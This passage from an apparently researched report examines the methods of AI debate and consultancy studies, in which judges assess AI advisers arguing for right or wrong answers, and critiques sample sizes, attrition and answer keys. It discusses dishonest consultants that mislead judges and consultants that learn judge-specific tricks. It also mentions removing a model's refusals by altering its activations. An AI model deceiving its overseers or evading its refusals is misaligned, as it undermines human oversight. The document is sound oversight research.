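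The fine-tuned judge then assessed advisers unlike those in its training data. It accepted only 36% of the answers defended by the initial Llama consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that this consultant was either less skilled than the earlier advisers or too different from them. No people judged the same transcripts, so we can't know whether they would have accepted as few of the answers.

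The researchers did check whether the advisers' success carried over to another LLM judge, a GPT-4o that hadn't been trained for judging. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against, while the debaters' skills were more general, at least between two models from the same company.

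Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also proposed in 2024 fine-tuning LLMs to judge debates. Training an LLM on correct answers should make it a better judge, but may make it a worse stand-in for human judges because it would stop making the mistakes people make. An LLM trained on human verdicts should learn to reproduce those mistakes, though only for the kinds of argument that people have already judged. Each time the debaters learn a new way to persuade, researchers would need new human verdicts to find out whether it works on people.

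## How these studies can mislead

After two pilots, researchers at New York University abandoned a study in which non-programmers judged arguments about code. The judges were right so often in consultancy that the researchers decided the experiment wasn't testing what they intended.

The researchers wanted consultants that could exploit a non-expert, as a superhuman system might, but didn't get them. In the first pilot, GPT-4-Turbo's arguments for wrong answers were sometimes absurd. In one case, a function that counted sentences beginning with "I" was given the input "Hello world", so the output was 0, but the consultant had to defend the answer 1. When the judge pressed it for a reason, it replied that the function applied an abstract condition, which the input met in a metaphorical sense. In a debate about counting palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards), the dishonest debater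 claimed that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes, then called that claim incorrect. It also admitted that its own answer was implausible.

The second pilot used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help whenever a prompt suggested lying or misleading, so the researchers had to remove those instructions. On these problems, the models defending right answers also made too many mistakes, so judges had to compare two bad arguments. One judge caught a consultant claiming that 14 is less than 5. Another trusted a consultant because it gave the same evidence whatever the judge asked, though a dishonest consultant could do the same.

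### Checking that the adviser can deceive

The researchers used judges' accuracy in consultancy as a check on the experiment. If a dishonest consultant can't fool the judge, there is no deception for an opponent to expose, and the study can't show whether debate works. They therefore didn't count the pilots as evidence against debate. The GPT-4 sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues were also a poor test by this standard, because dishonest consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time.

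For this check, researchers need to report separately how often judges believe honest and dishonest consultants, because overall accuracy in consultancy also falls when honest consultants argue badly. They also need enough sessions to measure both rates. Each pilot had ten consultancies, of which about five would have had a dishonest consultant. Even if dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time on average, all five would fail in about 8% of pilots ($0.6^5$). The transcripts are better evidence than the accuracy figures that these consultants were poor deceivers.

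The check can also bias the results. If researchers abandon experiments in which judges do well with a consultant and finish those in which they do badly, the published studies will tend to show a large advantage for debate. It would be safer to try out the consultants on separate questions, decide in advance how often they must succeed, and only then run the comparison.

After the pilots, the researchers suggested that they might get more persuasive liars by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, an open model, or by using AI companies' internal models that don't refuse requests. One reader of the results thought fine-tuning might be unnecessary, since people could already suppress a model's refusals by altering its internal activations. That might have solved the problem of Claude's refusals. But GPT-4-Turbo argued badly, and removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model argue better.

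The other objection was that the judges hardly used the search box. The reader doubted that they resembled the people who would oversee very capable systems, and noted that they hadn't tried the obvious tactic of asking both models what to search for. This is a fair criticism. The judges' earlier work for Khan and colleagues may have accustomed them to relying on verified quotations instead of looking for evidence themselves. A future study could train judges to search, or require one search before the verdict, to find out whether searching helps when judges do it.

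### Whether newer models solve the problem

Newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose their policies and did about eight hours of paid research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

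Models that can persuade people on policy questions may not be able to defend a wrong answer about code. A policy question has no correct answer to check against, and a persuader can make a strong case for either side using true statements. The consultant in the code study had to defend an output that a few lines of arithmetic could refute.

The AI systems' advantage also depended on how much they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Debate experiments limit length too. Carro and colleagues gave each debater at most 300 words for the whole debate, about the length of one unrestricted AI message in the persuasion study. Word limits make comparisons of debate with consultancy fairer, but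 they may also make consultants less dangerous than they would be in ordinary use.

Other results from the persuasion study are more worrying for consultancy. Across types of persuader, the average number of checkable claims per conversation correlated strongly with persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$). However, the participants had no particular reason to suspect deception, while a judge in consultancy knows that the adviser may be arguing for a false answer.

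Recent models seem able to mislead non-experts on obscure factual claims. The most direct evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant. Of the 41 people who had the right answer before a consultancy, 18 gave it up. Whether recent models can also mislead human judges on code or mathematics is still an open question.

### Judges who already know the answer

One judge in the code study explained that they had found the answer themselves by working through the computation step by step. A correct verdict reached this way doesn't show whether the advisers helped. Hiding a source text from judges largely prevents this problem. When no text is hidden, researchers can ask judges for an answer before any adviser speaks.

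Dropping everyone whose first answer is right creates a different error. Suppose 100 judges guess between two answers. About 50 are right, and the researchers drop them. If the other 50 guess again, about 25 will be right, so accuracy will seem to have risen from 0% to 50% although nobody learned anything.

A milder version of this may have affected the basic debate condition in Carro and colleagues' study, where participants started below 50%. A control group that answers twice, with irrelevant reading in between, would show how large this effect is.

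### Selected and practised judges

Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 recruits, so their 88% accuracy in debates is an estimate for capable judges. Judges differed most when facing dishonest consultants, so removing the weakest judges probably raised accuracy in consultancy more than in debate. If so, debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy may be larger among unselected people. Researchers could check this by also giving the main test to a random sample of the rejected recruits.

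By the time of that test, the judges had also given 2,362 verdicts in the trial runs, or about 112 each, and they gave about 45 more each in the main test. Even without feedback, they could get used to the models' style. Such practice matters less for comparing formats when researchers mix them in a random order, as Khan's team did, than when one format comes largely or entirely before the other, as in the studies by Michael and by Rahman.

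Giving each person a single session removes the problem, but the results then describe beginners. Hackenburg and colleagues instead let participants return for several conversations, included the number of earlier conversations in their statistical model, and checked that AI's advantage also appeared in people's first session.

### Careless judges and outside help

Some wrong verdicts are slips. Khan and colleagues read their judges' explanations and found that the judge had meant to choose the other answer in 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 3% of those in consultancies. Without the explanations, these verdicts would have looked like successful deceptions. There were few of them (about five altogether), but slips are presumably more common among judges who have less training and know that nobody will read their reasons.

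Paying people by the task rewards speed, so online studies need some test of attention. Carro and colleagues asked a question about an uncontroversial detail of the debate or consultancy, and removed people who failed it or finished very quickly. Pay may also have affected effort. Participants in the basic debate condition earned £16.93 an hour on average, and those in consultancy earned £11.48. The cause of this gap is unclear, because the researchers adjusted payments during the study and hourly pay also depends on how fast people work. Still, the gap means the two groups may have differed in more than the format they saw.

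Participants who seem careful may be getting answers from a chatbot, or may be automated programs. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult chatbots, books or the internet, but participants could still have used a second device. Their results make widespread cheating unlikely, however. Even a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, was right far more often than people were before reading a debate. If many participants had been chatbots, or had consulted one from the start, their starting accuracy should have been much higher.

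Some people could still have turned to a chatbot only after the debate. Suppose a share $s$ of the judges did so and were then right 85% of the time, while everyone else stayed at 41.3%. To produce the final accuracy of 57.6%, $s$ would need to satisfy

$$0.85\,s + 0.413\,(1-s) = 0.576$$

which gives $s \approx 0.37$. More than a third of the judges would have had to cheat, and they would have had to do so in debate but hardly at all in consultancy, where accuracy fell slightly. A smaller number of cheats could still account for a few points of the improvement.

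Programs that click at random would pull accuracy towards 50% in every condition and make real differences between formats harder to see.

Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the conversations. They acknowledge that this may have slowed their human persuaders. A determined participant could still retype a chatbot's answer. Supervised sessions are safer but cost more. A cheaper safeguard is to write questions that depend on a text no chatbot has seen. Public-domain stories are less suitable now that many chatbots can search the web.

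### Errors in the answer key

A judge can also lose a point for a correct answer. Besides the ban on supersonic flights, the study by Carro and colleagues has a doubtful item on 3D bioprinting. The general statement marked as true is that printing technologies "have enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and the one marked as false is that nobody has done this yet. Someone who knows that laboratories have printed tissues, but not a working heart or kidney, could reasonably choose the second statement and be counted as holding an erroneous belief.

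The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate if the errors are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge picks the answer that is really right, and $e$ the share of questions where the key is wrong. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p - e(2p-1)$$

Suppose judges are really right 90% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. If a random 10% of the answer key is wrong, they would score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so random errors make debate's advantage look smaller than it is. Errors that follow a pattern could bias the comparison in either direction.

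Before reading any debate, Gemini 3 Flash gave answers that matched the answer key 93% of the time on the statements Carro's judges had to choose between. Most of the key's answers are therefore probably correct, unless the model repeats the researchers' misconceptions. An expert could start by checking the items on which several strong models' answers differ from the key. In studies with a hidden text, the debaters can check the key, as they did for Michael and colleagues by rating whether the official answer was correct.

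### People missing from the results

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, a loss of about 27%. They excluded some people for failing the attention check or finishing too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the belief groups.

Randomly removing participants from the larger group, so that half the sample holds false beliefs, doesn't favour debate or consultancy. But the sample's average accuracy doesn't show how accurate the public would be. Removing people also discards data that the researchers could have kept by giving the larger group less weight.

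The attention check is a bigger concern because people took it after the debate or consultancy. If debates are harder to follow than consultancies, more of their readers will fail the check and be excluded, leaving judges who are unusually good at following debates. Part of debate's apparent gain in accuracy would then come from excluding weaker judges.

The results for the basic debate condition cover 92 people. If this condition lost people at the same rate as the study as a whole, about 125 started it and about 33 are missing from the results. Accuracy after debate was 58% among the 92, but it would have been 42% if all 33 missing people had been wrong and 69% if all had been right. Neither extreme is plausible, and the random removals make a strong bias less likely. If the missing people had been right half the time, accuracy would have been about 56%.

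Dropout was much lower in the persuasion experiments, where between 3.5% and 5.0% of people matched with a partner gave no final answer. In two of the four experiments, though, fewer people dropped out when they talked to an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated Lee bounds. This method removes enough of the highest results from the condition that kept more people to match the losses in the other condition, then repeats the calculation with the lowest results removed instead. AI kept an advantage over people in both cases.

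Debate studies could do the same. They could also test attention before the adviser speaks, so that the format can't affect who passes, and report how many people were lost from each condition.

### Comparing debate with consultancy directly

Carro and colleagues summarise their main finding by saying that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. The p-value is .028 for the improvement after debate and 1.0 for the change after consultancy. But each test compares a group with its own starting point, and neither compares debate with consultancy.

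One debate format can show a statistically significant gain and another not, even when there is little evidence that one is better than the other. Suppose one format raises accuracy by 10 points and another by 6, each with a standard error of 4 points. The first gain is significant because it is 2.5 times its standard error, while the second is only 1.5 times. But the difference between the gains is 4 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}$, or about 5.7, so chance could easily produce it.

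A direct comparison of final accuracy uses the 53 of 92 people who were right after debate and the 39 of 80 who were right after consultancy:

$$0.576 - 0.4875 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.576 \times 0.424}{92} + \frac{0.4875 \times 0.5125}{80}} = 0.089 \pm 0.149$$

The advantage for debate is 9 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to +24. The table gives three other comparisons. All these figures were calculated for this report from the published percentages, not taken from the researchers' own analysis.

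| Debate minus consultancy | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the session | −10 points | −25 to +5 |
| Accuracy after the session | +9 | −6 to +24 |
| Change in accuracy | +19 | +2 to +36 |
| Accuracy after, adjusted for first answers | +12 | −1 to +26 |

The change in accuracy gives the strongest result (p ≈ .03), but about half of the 19-point difference between the groups comes from their different starting accuracies, which may be due to chance. The result also wouldn't remain statistically significant after a correction as strict as the one the researchers applied to their own tests. That correction raised the p-value for debate from about .003 to .028.

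It is fairer to compare people who gave the same first answer:

| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

The adjusted figure of 12 points comes from averaging these rates as if both groups had started with the same mix of right and wrong answers. It is probably the best single estimate of debate's advantage in this study, but its uncertainty interval narrowly includes zero.

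The second table also suggests a different account of how debate helped, in which its advantage came from people who started with the right answer. They were much less likely to abandon it after debate than after consultancy, while people who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often after either. This makes sense, because a consultant defending the right answer can correct someone without an opponent's help, but without an opponent nobody contradicts a consultant defending the wrong one. The 33-point difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (the interval runs from 15 to 51), but it was found by looking through the data afterwards, so a new study needs to confirm it.

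Even a clear difference in results between debate and consultancy wouldn't be entirely due to the second adviser, because participants in consultancy questioned the consultant, whereas those in debate only read a transcript.

### How many judgements a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many independent judgements in each condition:

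$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Telling 75% accuracy from 85% takes about 250 judgements per condition ($7.84 \times 0.315 / 0.01$). Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so telling 80% from 85% takes about 900.

Human studies of debate are often much smaller. If the true difference in final accuracy between Carro's debate and consultancy conditions were 9 points, groups of 92 and 80 people would produce a significant result only about 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take almost 500 people in each group. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants across all five conditions. They assumed a medium effect, which in a simple comparison of two groups would be half a standard deviation, or about 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Few differences between debate and consultancy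 in human studies are that large.

Published significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the real difference, because only a large observed difference counts as significant in a small sample.

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, which they aren't when several people judge the same question. If a question has a misleading wrong answer, it may fool most of its judges, and the fifth verdict on it will add less information than the first. Let $m$ be the number of judgements per question and $\rho$ the correlation between verdicts on the same question. The effective number of judgements is then

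$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Khan and colleagues collected about 240 judgements per condition on 47 questions, or about five per question. If judgements of the same question have a correlation of 0.1, those 240 are equivalent to about 170 independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 110, and if judges always agreed about each question, to only 47. If the published tests treated all judgements as independent and the correlation was 0.1, correcting for it would raise the p-value for the static formats from .001 to about .005, which is still strong evidence, and the p-value for the interactive formats from .048 to about .09.

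The actual loss of precision from reusing questions may be smaller. Pooling several verdicts on the same question raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%, which couldn't have happened if judges had mostly made the same mistakes. Every question also appeared in all four formats, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out when the formats are compared. The small number of questions matters more for the claim that people are right in 88% of debates, since a different set of 47 questions could easily have been harder or easier.

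Using more questions with fewer judges on each would help. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off by simulating human ratings of things like toxic comments, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. When only the majority's answer mattered, the best use of a fixed budget was to rate as many examples as possible, with a few raters each. Fewer examples with more than ten raters each worked better for measuring how far people disagreed. Debate questions have right answers, unlike many judgements of toxicity, so the exact numbers may not apply to them. But a study of average accuracy should probably use many questions with a few judges each, and a study of which questions mislead people should probably use fewer questions with more judges each.

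A statistical model can account for the remaining overlap between judgements. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted one with a separate adjustment for each participant and each persuader, so that repeated judgements involving a few unusually easy-going participants or gifted persuaders wouldn't count as independent evidence. A debate study would need such an adjustment for each judge and each question. But a statistical model can't make up for having too few questions, and suitable ones are scarce, as Khan's team found with QuALITY.
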